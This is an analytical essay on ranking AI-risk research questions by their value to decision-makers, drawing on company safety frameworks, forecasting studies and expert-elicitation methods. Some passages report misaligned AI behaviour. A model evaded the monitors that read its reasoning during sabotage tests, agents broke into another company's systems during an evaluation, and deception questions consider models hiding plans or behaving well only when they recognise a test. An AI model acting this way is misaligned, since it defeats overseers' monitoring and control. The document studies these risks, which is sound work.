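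Releasing a model, starting a large training run, passing a law and closing a research programme are mostly threshold decisions. Dividing a research budget, choosing how readily a model should refuse borderline requests and deciding how much to monitor are decisions of degree. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power used by its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored, and a developer can choose to do more or less.

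Many real decisions fall between a choice of two options and a decision of degree. For example, the developer might also be able to choose a limited release. Each step from one option to the next has its own threshold, and the more steps there are, the more the choice resembles a decision of degree.

### When a change of mind changes nothing

One of the sceptics in the 2023 project described by Rosenberg and colleagues saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that most of humanity would die, writing that both forecasts "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". Going from 1% to 25% scores 0.86 bits of divergence, more than five times as much as the developer's most alarming possible answer, the "yes" to C. If the sceptic is right, even that large a change in belief should not change a policymaker's decision.

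Whether the sceptic is right depends on the policy. In this example, where all the numbers are invented, the catastrophe is a loss of 10,000 units. A rule that makes companies report dangerous test results causes a loss of 1 unit and prevents a tenth of the harm from the catastrophe, so its threshold is 1 / (0.1 × 10,000), or 0.1%. Both forecasts are far above that. A long international pause causes a loss of 500 units and prevents half of the harm, so its threshold is 10%. Someone whose forecast is 25% should support the pause, and someone whose forecast is 1% should oppose it.

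The sceptic's remark therefore holds for cheap measures but not for expensive ones. It also fails when the decision is about how much to do. A government choosing how much to spend on safety research should usually spend more at 25% than at 1%, unless it is already spending as much as researchers can use well.

A debate about whether the risk is 1% or 25% may be about whether to pause AI development, even if the participants think they are discussing AI policy in general. If they named that decision, they would see which of their disagreements matter to it.

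### What a test result triggers

Leading AI companies have published policies on how they will respond if tests show that a model has become dangerous. Such a policy would be very useful for ranking questions, because it would name in advance who decides, the threshold and the response. But it has to be binding, so that a particular result makes the company do something it might not otherwise do, and nobody inside the company can waive that requirement.

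OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the most direct trigger. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. But OpenAI writes that specification itself, and its leaders can reject the recommendations of its internal Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker protection. It must then acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the rival and judge that the overall risk will not meaningfully rise.

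The rule had its first real test in August 2026, with a model called Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for the model. It paused work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework and quoted a White House official who said OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

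By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. It announced this in *Path to Astra* (2026), where it also declared the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI had already restarted a large training run on 28 August, and it released Astra on 3 September.

The evidence clearly led OpenAI to delay parts of the work, tighten its controls and initially limit access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. How much of this the written rule caused is less clear. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, so it might have slowed down without any framework. It never halted all development of Astra. The rule is worded like a threshold decision, but in practice the result influenced how long OpenAI waited and how much protection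 it added, which are matters of degree.

Another finding about Astra, reported in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), was that it could control its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read, better than its predecessor could. When testers asked it to carry out sabotage, it could sometimes evade those monitors. OpenAI still released Astra, with monitoring as one of its layers of protection. OpenAI reasoned that the failures came largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions overall. The finding might well change a researcher's forecast about whether monitoring will keep working, but it did not cross OpenAI's threshold for this release.

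Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whether a dangerous result requires a pause depends partly on competitors. The policy calls a model "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic promises to delay such a model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model and it cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It makes the same promise if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case and its own protections fall short of theirs. In other situations, it would "strongly consider" pausing.

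Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's earlier policy included a commitment to pause. Anthropic gives a collective-action argument for the change. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. In the formula for precautions, rivals reduce r, the share of the harm that a pause would prevent, and so raise the threshold for pausing. This reasoning is coherent, and it means that learning how good its competitors' safeguards are could be worth more to Anthropic than another test of its own model.

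The policy's procedural promises are firmer. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days if it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly. If it goes ahead largely because rivals pose similar risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the risk report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide. A test result can therefore force disclosure more reliably than a delay.

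Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), crossing one commits the company to an assessment and a response plan, but not to any particular decision. The plan may include changing the alert threshold if the company judges that the risk is still acceptable and the dangerous level is still distant. A model that does reach the dangerous level can't go on general release until an internal governance function accepts the remaining risk, and it can consider how well other companies protect similar models when making that judgement. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* concludes that the framework "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability".

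Loose triggers have some merit because tests of dangerous abilities are still crude, and a rigid rule tied to one test would exclude every other kind of evidence from the decision. Leaders who use their judgement can respond to more of what researchers find. But loose triggers also make questions harder to rank, because outsiders have to infer the leaders' real threshold from cases like Astra.

Government orders bind AI companies more strictly than the companies' own policies do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive suspending access by foreign nationals to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The directive applied regardless of Anthropic's own policy. Anthropic had to withdraw both models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About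 the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

But an order can bind a company without committing the government to act on a given result. To rank questions for the government, a researcher would need to know what evidence would lead it to restrict a model or lift a restriction. That is hard to find out. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration would not disclose details of its voluntary scheme for testing models before release.

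### Deciders who disagree

The same answer can settle one decision-maker's choice and be useless to another. For question C, suppose everyone agrees that an unsafe model has about a 17% chance of producing a "yes" and a safe model about a 4% chance, as the developer's forecasts imply. The decision-makers still differ in their current estimate of the risk, their threshold, or both.

| Decider | Current risk | Threshold | Risk after "yes" | Risk after "no" | Effect of the answer |
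|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 6% | 10% | 20% | 5.3% | A "yes" stops the release |
| Regulator | 6% | 3% | 20% | 5.3% | None: restricts the model anyway |
| Hospital | 1% | 3% | 3.8% | 0.9% | A "yes" stops it using the model |
| Investor | 1% | 10% | 3.8% | 0.9% | None: invests anyway |

A question can matter to only one of two people who hold the same view. The developer and the regulator agree on all the facts, but only the developer needs the study. A question can also matter to people who disagree. The hospital's and the developer's estimates of the risk differ by a factor of six, yet a "yes" would change both their plans.

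Some answers matter only because they would persuade somebody else. Suppose the developer's safety team puts the risk at 15% and would hold the model back whatever the answer to C. The chief executive makes the decision, though, and a "yes" would change the chief executive's mind. The team estimates that a "yes" has a 6.1% chance and would raise its risk estimate to 41%, at which a release has an expected payoff of about −31. The team should therefore value the study at 0.061 × 31, or about 1.9, for its chance of preventing that release. This is nearly four times the study's value to the chief executive.

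This only works if the chief executive trusts the study. The team wants a "yes", and a chief executive who knows that may discount one. When a study is meant to persuade, it may be worth paying more for an outsider to run it. Anthropic's policy reflects this concern. External reviewers of its risk reports may not have a financial interest in the company, and should not be organisations that depend entirely on its business.

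Competitors can be third parties too. Anthropic's promises depend partly on what rivals can demonstrate, so a rival that published strong evidence of its own safety could help bring one of those promises into force, even if the rival learned nothing new about its own model.

### Ranking for one decider or for a community

Ranking questions for one named decision-maker gives the score a clear meaning, because there is one set of payoffs and one deadline, and somebody can check afterwards whether the answer changed the choice. A ranking for "the field" can give weight to people who have no decision to make. It can also rank a question that would decide one company's choice below questions that are mildly interesting to everyone.

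Published research, however, reaches many decision-makers at once. The previous section showed how the values of questions A, B and C change with the developer's threshold. Suppose five developers share the same forecasts and total stakes but have thresholds of 5%, 7%, 9%, 10% and 15%. Question C, about unwatched behaviour, is the most valuable for three of them. But across all five, the total value is 3.35 for B (whether the model is incapable of serious harm), 1.95 for C and 1.0 for A (the source of the good behaviour). B has the highest total because it is worth a great deal to the two most cautious developers. A funder who polled the five and went with the majority would pick C, which is worth less to the group than B.

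Adding the values up assumes that a unit is worth the same to everyone. That can be reasonable inside one organisation. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* proves that each department can calculate the most it should pay for an answer and get the same figure as headquarters would. The result requires that they share an attitude to risk that doesn't change with wealth, and that the department's financial payoffs are independent of those elsewhere. AI developers meet neither condition, because they weigh catastrophe differently and one developer's release changes the risks and profits of the others.

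Company and government responses can also substitute for each other. Some forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute argued that governments have less need to restrict AI releases when companies hold back voluntarily. If so, an answer that could persuade both a company and a government to stop a dangerous release is not worth twice as much as an answer that could persuade only one of them.

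The longer a study takes, the more reason there is to consider several possible deciders. OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a public release of Astra in 27 days. A safety team could have run a quick test in time for that decision, but a year-long study would have finished eleven months too late. It makes sense to name one decider for the quick test and use their threshold. The longer study can only help whoever faces a similar choice next year, so its sponsor should list several likely deciders, estimate a threshold for each and add up the answer's value to each, allowing for any overlap.

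## Collecting candidate questions and making them answerable

The developer's questions were easy to score because someone had already thought of them. Usually someone has to build the list first, and any crux they leave out goes unranked. People have built such lists by talking through disagreements in pairs, mapping the literature, running transcripts through language models and interviewing experts. Most of the questions they collect are too vague to score, so someone has to reword them until it's clear what would count as a "yes".

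### Double crux

*Double crux* is a conversation technique from the Center for Applied Rationality. Two people who disagree each look for beliefs that their own position depends on. They then try to find one claim they disagree about, where either person would change their position if they turned out to be wrong about that claim. If they find one, they can investigate it instead of the original question.

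In the previous section, the developer's chief executive put the risk from the new model at 6% and the safety team put it at 15%. Suppose they discover that both would put it at 3% if they knew the company's monitoring could stop a harmful action in time, and at 30% if they knew it could not. The chief executive is 89% confident that it could, and the team is 56% confident. That difference accounts for the whole gap between their estimates, so finding out whether the monitoring could stop a harmful action in time would end the disagreement.

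Question C, whether the model misbehaves when unwatched, is a poor double crux. The two sides already agree on what each answer would show. A "yes" would raise their estimates to 20% and 41%, and a "no" would lower them to about 5% and 13%. In both cases the two estimates would still be far apart.

McCaslin and colleagues measure this with the *value of discrimination*, the amount by which two people's disagreement should shrink, on average, once they learn the answer. They define disagreement as how much each person would gain from adopting the other's forecast if the other were right, and they weight the answers by a compromise between the two people's probabilities. The score is negative if the answer would probably increase the disagreement. By this measure, the monitoring question removes all of the disagreement and question C removes less than 3% of it. Yet C could still stop the release.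 Double crux is good at finding why two people disagree, but it can miss questions like C that could change a decision.

The technique also produces at most one question per conversation. Someone with five weak reasons for a view may have no single crux, because giving up any one of them would not change their mind.

### Maps of hypotheses

A map can cover a whole debate without bringing the participants together. In August 2019, Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published "Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment", a diagram of controversial claims and how they bear on one another. Shah was then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes “Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment”* (2019).

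The map has about fifteen key hypotheses. One is that AI capabilities will jump suddenly on the way to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches people at almost all economically useful mental work. Another is that today's machine learning methods will lead to AGI without fundamental changes. Cottier and Shah left out claims that seemed uncontroversial among safety researchers and focused on the part of the debate that interested them.

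Some of the arrows lead to research approaches. Anyone who doubts that current methods will scale has a reason to prefer foundational research, and anyone who expects a sudden jump has less reason to rely on trial and error. But the arrows indicate only loose support, and the map gives no probabilities for them or payoffs for the research approaches, so a reader can't tell how much a sudden jump matters to the choice between approaches.

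In 2021, the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project set out to turn a map of cruxes into software that could use probability estimates for "exploration, planning, and/or decision support", in the words of *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), builds on Cottier and Shah's diagram with a literature review and conversations with experts. The model covers analogies and prior beliefs about AI, the routes to advanced systems, the speed of progress, and the ways people might lose control. It also includes the effect of different kinds of safety research, which Cottier and Shah had treated more loosely.

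The software can take probabilities, but they have to be collected separately. Englander, a project member, wrote while the work was under way that the team had not yet got to much of the quantitative part or the formal elicitation. A funder could use the structure but would still have to specify its own decision and payoffs.

Maps are most useful for showing which questions depend on each other. In the developer's example, A and B were worth nothing separately and 0.75 together, which a flat list would not show. However, a hypothesis can connect to everything on the map even if nobody expects to learn more about it, so the number of arrows leaving a box doesn't measure a question's value.

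### Extracting disputes from transcripts

Drawing a map takes a lot of reading, and the map reflects what its makers find interesting. Koçak and colleagues, who first posted their study in December 2025, automated much of the reading. Their corpus now covers nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, up to March 2026. Two language models independently break each guest's statements into conclusions and premises, and a third compares their work with the source and produces the final version. This process yielded 1,943 conclusions about AI risk.

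The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, but in only 26% of the pairs about AI and human relationships. Most of the apparently opposed speakers in the relationships debate therefore had no shared claim in dispute that a crux could help settle.

Looking for root disagreements also prevents double counting. For example, LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about whether AI capabilities will arrive gradually, and four of their other disagreements derive from that one. A list that included all five would count the same question five times.

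The comparison also shows that people's main points of disagreement differ from their main topics of discussion. Claims about present or past facts made up 38.6% of the premises in the existential-risk arguments but only 19.0% of the root disagreements. Forecasts made up 10.7% of the premises and 25.7% of the root disagreements. Choosing candidate questions by how often their topics come up would therefore produce too many questions about facts that both sides accept.

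The raw output is far too long to rank. The existential-risk debate alone yielded 12,761 root disagreements, many of them the same dispute between different pairs of speakers. Koçak and colleagues had the models group the causal arguments in that debate into 70 mechanisms, then sorted these by hand under broader questions. The most common pessimistic mechanism, a misaligned superintelligence whose goals have no place for humans, appears in 14 arguments by 12 speakers. That count measures how popular an argument is among podcast guests. It can't show whether an answer would change anyone's mind, because Koçak and colleagues don't attach probabilities or decisions to the premises.

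The extraction seems reliable enough for making a list. Two doctoral students checked the arguments that the models had drawn from 30 summaries, looking for omissions as well as inventions. In the November 2025 version, at least one student had reservations about 11 of 109 arguments. By June 2026, after changes to the system, they accepted 196 of 200 arguments from the same summaries without reservation.

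### The conditional trees study

McCaslin and colleagues went further than these projects by scoring the cruxes they collected. Between May 2022 and October 2023 they interviewed 24 people for about an hour each. Three were superforecasters and 21 were experts, found through the team's funders and networks. Thirteen of the experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 above 10%.

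Each interview began with that probability. The interviewer then asked for events that were at least 10% likely to happen by an early date, usually 2030, and that would raise the forecast a lot. The interviewee picked the best one, or combined several, and gave a new forecast assuming it had happened. They repeated this for later dates, usually 2050 and 2070. The result is a *conditional tree*, a series of events leading towards the ultimate question, with a new forecast at each step. The team offered $1,000 for an interview that led to one of the most valuable questions.

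Question writers on the team turned the answers into 75 resolvable questions by the study's count, although its appendix marks 15 of these as not completed. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute forecasting each question, and five colleagues of the team stood in for the experts. These judgements largely decided which questions went on to a longer test, in which the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each. The superforecasters scored 13 of the study's questions and 10 popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

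Nine of the study's 13 questions scored higher than all 10 platform questions. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, the study's were on average nine times as informative as the platform's, a statistically significant difference (p = .025). Among later questions, the study's were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

The comparison somewhat overstates how much the interviews helped. Most of the 13 questions had already done well in the quick round, with the same superforecasters or with the experts' stand-ins, whereas the team chose the platform questions for their popularity. The people who wrote the platform questions also weren't trying to predict extinction. Asking for informative questions and then screening them clearly works better than taking the most popular ones, but we can't tell from the study how much of the gain came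 from the interviews and how much from the screening.

The interviews produced questions that the platforms lacked. Alignment made up 20% of the topics in the study's set and 12% in the platforms' set, while harms from AI made up 20% and 7%, respectively. One team member compared 31 alignment prompts with the platforms' existing questions and judged that only two were already mostly or fully covered.

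The top score, 6.34% of the maximum, went to a scenario in which AI systems kill more than a million people by 2050 without any human intending it, and the world's response does little to prevent a repeat. The second-highest score, 3.55%, went to "administrative disempowerment", in which AI systems shut a substantial share of some country's people out of their money, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs by 2030.

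Both scores depend heavily on one person. For administrative disempowerment, one superforecaster's score was 25% of the maximum, so the other seven must have averaged about 0.5%. That forecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Half of this person's total extinction risk (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%) therefore lay in worlds where the event had happened. The answer is coherent, and McCaslin and colleagues reasonably kept it, since one outlier among eight people may represent a real faction in a larger group, but it is weak evidence for ranking the question second.

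Eleven experts scored some of the same questions, with four to six answering each. Their average extinction forecast was 17%, compared with the superforecasters' 0.25%. The two groups valued rather different things.

| Question | Answer due by | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes mass deaths and the response is ineffectual | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| Administrative disempowerment | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
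| Developers shut down an AI that seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Specialists judge extinction-level pathogens feasible | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI spending is high, alignment is hard and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

Both groups learned something from concrete harms, but the experts put much more weight on whether anyone had aligned an advanced system. The experts also found later questions more informative, at an average of 5.9% of the maximum, compared with 0.63% for questions due by 2030. This is a problem for anyone planning research now, because the answers these experts would find most informative are decades away.

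Within each group, no difference between individual questions was statistically significant. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between the superforecasters' quick scores and their careful ones two months later was only 0.03. The question about deep learning revenue got a zero from every forecaster who answered it in the quick round, but came third overall in the careful round. For later questions the correlation was 0.99, probably because the mass-deaths question received one extreme score both times. The study is much better evidence that the method finds informative questions than that any particular question belongs at the top.

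### What the interviews missed

McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the process is laborious and suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future. They also report problems with the interviews. Experts tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events rather than less dramatic but more likely ones. Interviewers stated the 10% minimum but didn't ask how likely each chosen event was, so they couldn't estimate its score during the interview. An interviewer might be drawn to a scenario that the expert believed would triple the risk, when a less striking event with five times the probability would have scored higher.

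The stand-ins were also a weak filter. For the 2030 questions, their rankings ran opposite to the experts' scores. The experts' second-highest-scoring 2030 question was about AI systems buying goods autonomously, which the team had drawn at random from the bottom half of the list. The team may well have discarded better questions.

Interviewers also asked by default for events that would raise the risk, and usually asked for reassuring ones only when the starting forecast was already very high. Question B, whether the developer's model is incapable of serious harm, is valuable mainly because a "yes" would be reassuring, so an interviewer who asked only for warning signs could easily miss it.

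The study scored changes in belief about extinction, not changes in decisions, and the lean towards bad news matters even more for decisions. The international pause in the previous section was worth supporting if the risk of catastrophe was above 10%. If we treat that catastrophe as extinction for simplicity, the experts' average forecast of 17% is already above the threshold, so another warning sign would not change their position. A reassuring answer might, because their forecast would fall to about 0.6 times its current level, or roughly 10%, if no developer has had to shut down a power-seeking system by 2050. The superforecasters' forecast is 0.25%, so only alarming answers could change their position.

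To collect questions for a decision, an interviewer could keep the same format but ask, "What could you learn before the deadline that would make you choose differently?" rather than what would raise the forecast most. An interviewee who plans to release a model would then look for bad news, or for good news if they plan to hold it back. It would also help to ask for the probability of each event immediately, so that the interviewee can replace an unlikely event with a likelier one.

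### Turning a worry into an answerable question

One expert in the study proposed a warning sign for 2030 in which a deployed AI system does something "bad/deceptive" and an investigation rules out a mistake. This is close to the developer's question C. Two careful people could easily disagree about whether it had happened, because "bad" might mean a rude reply or a stolen bank account.

The question writers wanted to keep as much of the expert's meaning as possible while making the answer clear, and to avoid questions that were almost certain to resolve one way. Their template included instructions to draft several versions and think of cases in which each version would give the wrong answer. They also considered how hard the question would be to resolve and how much effort it would require from forecasters.

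Their final version counts as a "yes" if any one of three things happens by 2030:

- A system from one of the top three AI labs does something its designers didn't intend, and an official or company inquiry finds that it acted, or may have acted, deceptively towards its developers or deployers.
- A system from one of those labs takes an unintended action that causes at least $10,000 of damage, and a panel of experts concludes that it was hiding its plan or deceiving people about it.
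- A top lab publicly reports that one of its state-of-the-art systems behaved deceptively or intentionally misrepresented its goals.

Raising or lowering the $10,000 threshold changes the score. In this example with invented numbers, a forecaster initially estimates the risk at 6% and considers three versions of the second condition.

| Minimum damage | Chance of "yes" | Risk after "yes" | Risk after "no" | Expected belief change (bits) |
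|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 66% | 7% | 4.1% | 0.0026 |
| $10 million | 20% | 14% | 4.0% | 0.0168 |
| $10 billion | 1% | 40% | 5.7% | 0.0072 |

The middle version scores best, because a "yes" is too common at the lowest threshold to mean much and so rare at the highest that the forecaster will probably learn nothing. With the developer's payoffs, the decision values would be 0, 0.8 and 0.3, so the middle version is also best for the developer's decision. The two measures won't always agree, since a decider who would act only at a 30% risk could use only the $10 billion version.

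A *false positive* is a case that counts as a "yes" although the original worry has not come true. The third condition would produce a clear one if a lab's researchers published the results of an artificial test in which the model deceived them, even though nobody had deployed the model and no harm occurred. The first condition is also broad, since the full wording includes passive deception. A coding assistant that left a failed test out of its summary could qualify if investigators said it "may have" been concealing the failure.

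A *false negative* is a case that realises the worry but counts as a "no". The most serious is undetected deception. The wording also excludes a company just outside the top three and harm that a system causes deliberately but openly, although the expert wrote "bad/deceptive" and might have wanted to include such harm. Some of these gaps are easy to close, but no wording can fix the problem of undetected deception, because a question can't resolve on evidence that nobody has. A "no" is therefore weaker reassurance than it appears.

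The last check is whether the wording still captures the original worry. One way to test this is to ask the expert who raised it how each awkward case would change their forecast. If a published laboratory test wouldn't change it but a concealed theft by a deployed system would double it, the question combines two different events. Here the third condition should be dropped, or should apply only to behaviour outside tests designed to provoke deception. The experts who scored this question gave it a 66% chance and would have raised their extinction forecasts by only about a tenth after a "yes", perhaps partly because of the loose wording.

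The top question among experts has a similar flaw. "No aligned AGI" resolves "yes" if, by 2070, no AI system both passes a set of ability tests and satisfies experts that it is aligned. That could happen because every advanced system is misaligned, or because nobody has built one. On average, a "yes" would raise the experts' extinction forecasts by half but lower the superforecasters' by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took it as a sign that AGI had not arrived. It would be clearer to ask whether AGI will exist by 2070 and, if so, whether any of it will be aligned.

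Even a well-defined event can give forecasters reasons both to raise and to lower a forecast. Will Aldred, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary of the study, questioned why experts thought extinction more likely after a warning shot, meaning an early, visible AI incident. Such an incident suggests that AI is dangerous, but it could also frighten governments and companies into acting. The mass-deaths question partly deals with this by requiring the response to be ineffectual. That requirement makes a "yes" much less likely, and the superforecasters put its probability at 6%.

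The developer can word question C in the same way. It might run the model 1,000 times on realistic tasks with working tools and no visible monitoring. The answer would be "yes" if outside reviewers found at least five runs in which the model knowingly did something harmful that nobody had asked for. An ambiguous instruction could produce a false positive, so the reviewers should read the instructions as well as the actions. A model that behaves well because it recognises the test would produce a false negative, so the developer would need to check for signs of this before treating a "no" as grounds for release.

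## Getting the probabilities from experts

Question C now has a precise wording, but the developer can't rank it without estimates of how likely a "yes" is and how much a "yes" would change the assessed risk. The obvious people to ask are researchers who have tested similar models.

Their answers will depend partly on how the developer asks. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes asking about 180 people on training courses how likely it was that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and how likely it was that the count was more than 2 million. The half who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities for both, on average. This is called *anchoring*, where the first number people see pulls their later estimates towards it. *Structured expert elicitation* is a fixed procedure for obtaining and combining experts' probabilities,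 and many of its steps exist to limit such errors.

### The numbers to ask for

For a yes-or-no question, each expert should give four numbers:

- the chance of a "yes"
- the forecast on the ultimate question after a "yes"
- the forecast after a "no"
- the current forecast, before anyone knows the answer

Any three of these fix the fourth, because the conditional forecasts must average back to the current one, weighted by the probability of each answer. Asking for all four lets the developer catch mistakes. Suppose an expert gives question C a 5% chance of a "yes" and forecasts 20% after a "yes", 6% after a "no" and 6% now. The expert expects a "no", so leaving the forecast at 6% after hearing one feels natural, but 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 6% = 6.7%, which doesn't match the current 6%. The forecast after a "no" could fall to 5.3%, or the current forecast could rise. The expert should decide which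 number to change, since the arithmetic alone doesn't determine which is wrong.

Forecasts can pass the check and still be wrong. An expert who starts from 6% may adjust too little, saying 13% after a "yes" when the evidence would justify 20%. If the same expert says 5.6% after a "no", the forecasts are coherent, but they reduce C's decision value from 0.5 to 0.15. One precaution is to ask half the experts for the conditional forecasts first and see whether the order changes the answers.

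The developer could also reverse the question and ask how likely a "yes" is if the model is unsafe, and how likely if it is safe. For C, the answers were about 17% and 4%. Combined with the current forecast, these answers determine the other probabilities through Bayes' rule, and the full set is always coherent. Researchers who know how models behave in tests may find these questions easier, but O'Hagan reports that there is essentially no research on which versions experts answer most reliably. He also considers conditional judgements appreciably harder than judgements about a single quantity. It seems worth asking both ways and discussing any gap between the results.

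The decider should supply the payoffs, because an expert on model behaviour has no special insight into how much a cancelled launch would cost the developer.

### The main procedures

The best-known procedures differ mainly in how much the experts talk to each other and in how their answers become one forecast.

In a *Delphi* study, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously. The organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers, often with the reasons behind them, and the experts can then revise their own. After two or more rounds, the organiser combines the final answers with a formula, such as a simple average. Anonymity stops junior experts from deferring to senior ones, but it also limits how much the experts can learn from each other, and it can hide confusion. When the European Food Safety Authority first tried a version for probability distributions, the experts' answers showed that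 they had not read or had not understood the emailed instructions.

The Sheffield method, *SHELF*, puts roughly four to eight experts in a room with a trained facilitator. It suits uncertain quantities, so for question C the experts would estimate the number of harmful runs in 1,000:

1. The experts review a shared dossier of evidence, such as results from earlier models, so that they don't rely only on what they happen to remember. They also practise on another question.
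2. Each expert privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible numbers. The facilitator asks them to imagine a report of a number just outside that range. If they would believe the report, the range is too narrow.
3. Each expert gives a median, and then two more numbers that divide the possibilities into four equally likely parts.
4. The facilitator reveals everyone's numbers and the experts explain their differences.
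5. The group agrees on the probabilities that a "rational impartial observer" might hold after listening to the discussion. The facilitator fits a curve to them, and the chance of a "yes" (five or more harmful runs) follows from the curve.

The imaginary observer is a clever device because the experts don't have to agree with each other, only on what a fair-minded observer would conclude after hearing them. O'Hagan, who helped to develop SHELF, says every group he has seen has managed this. But a group can agree on a bad number. At a 2014 workshop on long-term illness among people over 85 in Britain, five experts agreed on a 20% chance that the rate would rise by more than 4% by 2035, although only one of them had privately put the chance below 25%. O'Hagan, who ran the workshop, says the group had reasons but concedes that the written record should have included them.

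Roger Cooke's method uses a test instead of discussion. The experts first answer *seed questions*, to which only the organiser knows the answers. The organiser then gives more weight to experts whose ranges are narrow and contain the true answer about as often as the experts said they would. For question C, the developer could use unpublished test results from its older models as seeds. Finding seed questions that resemble questions about human extinction would be much harder.

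Experts using Cooke's method usually give a median and a range that should contain the truth 90% or 95% of the time. Such wide ranges are hard to judge. When O'Hagan asked a class for an upper limit on the length of a taxi journey, the first answers averaged about 90 minutes whether the class had to be 95% sure or "almost sure". Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, report that in typical studies 55–75% of true values fall outside the range between the quartiles, which is only modestly more than the expected 50%. But 20–45% fall outside ranges that should miss only 2%. SHELF's use of quartiles therefore looks sensible.

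*IDEA* (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) combines features of the other methods. Experts answer alone, compare answers, discuss their differences with a facilitator and then answer again in private. The organiser combines the second set of answers, so the experts don't have to agree.

According to O'Hagan, nobody can say which of these procedures is the most accurate. A proper test would randomly assign many real experts to different procedures, and repeat this for many questions whose answers later became known. The closest existing evidence favours Cooke's weights over equal weights, but it comes from using weights based on some seed questions to predict the others. It doesn't show how well the weights work on the questions people care about.

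So a developer can reasonably choose between the protocols on practical grounds. O'Hagan's one-day workshop covered three quantities, while a list of 20 cruxes requires 80 numbers from each expert. The developer could use IDEA or Delphi for the whole list and keep SHELF for the two or three questions that determine the top of the ranking.

### What recent AI surveys asked

Two large surveys have ranked AI research areas and AI risks by expert opinion. Neither collected the numbers in the list above.

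In *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), 53 of 515 invited researchers rated areas of technical research from a list of 105, scoring importance and tractability from 1 to 5. The importance score was how strongly they agreed that resolving an area's core challenges and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability score was how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to score each area's "promise".

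Research on how new abilities emerge as models grow came first, with a score of 21.25 (5.00 × 4.25). But only three people had rated its importance, and if one of them had chosen "agree" instead of "strongly agree", it would have fallen to third place. Multiplying the ratings also treats a 4 as twice as good as a 2, and an agreement scale doesn't justify that. Numbering the same answers from 0 to 4 would change the order of some lower-ranked areas. O'Brien and colleagues warn that the sample is small and call the results directional.

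The importance question assumes that the research has succeeded and somebody has used it, which is a bigger limitation for ranking cruxes. Six of the ten highest-scoring areas concern better tests for dangerous capabilities. A test reduces harm only if some result would make a company or government act differently, and respondents never had to name such a result. Tractability is more useful here because it gives a rough idea of whether a study would produce anything.

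*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study run between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each of the 24 risks had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

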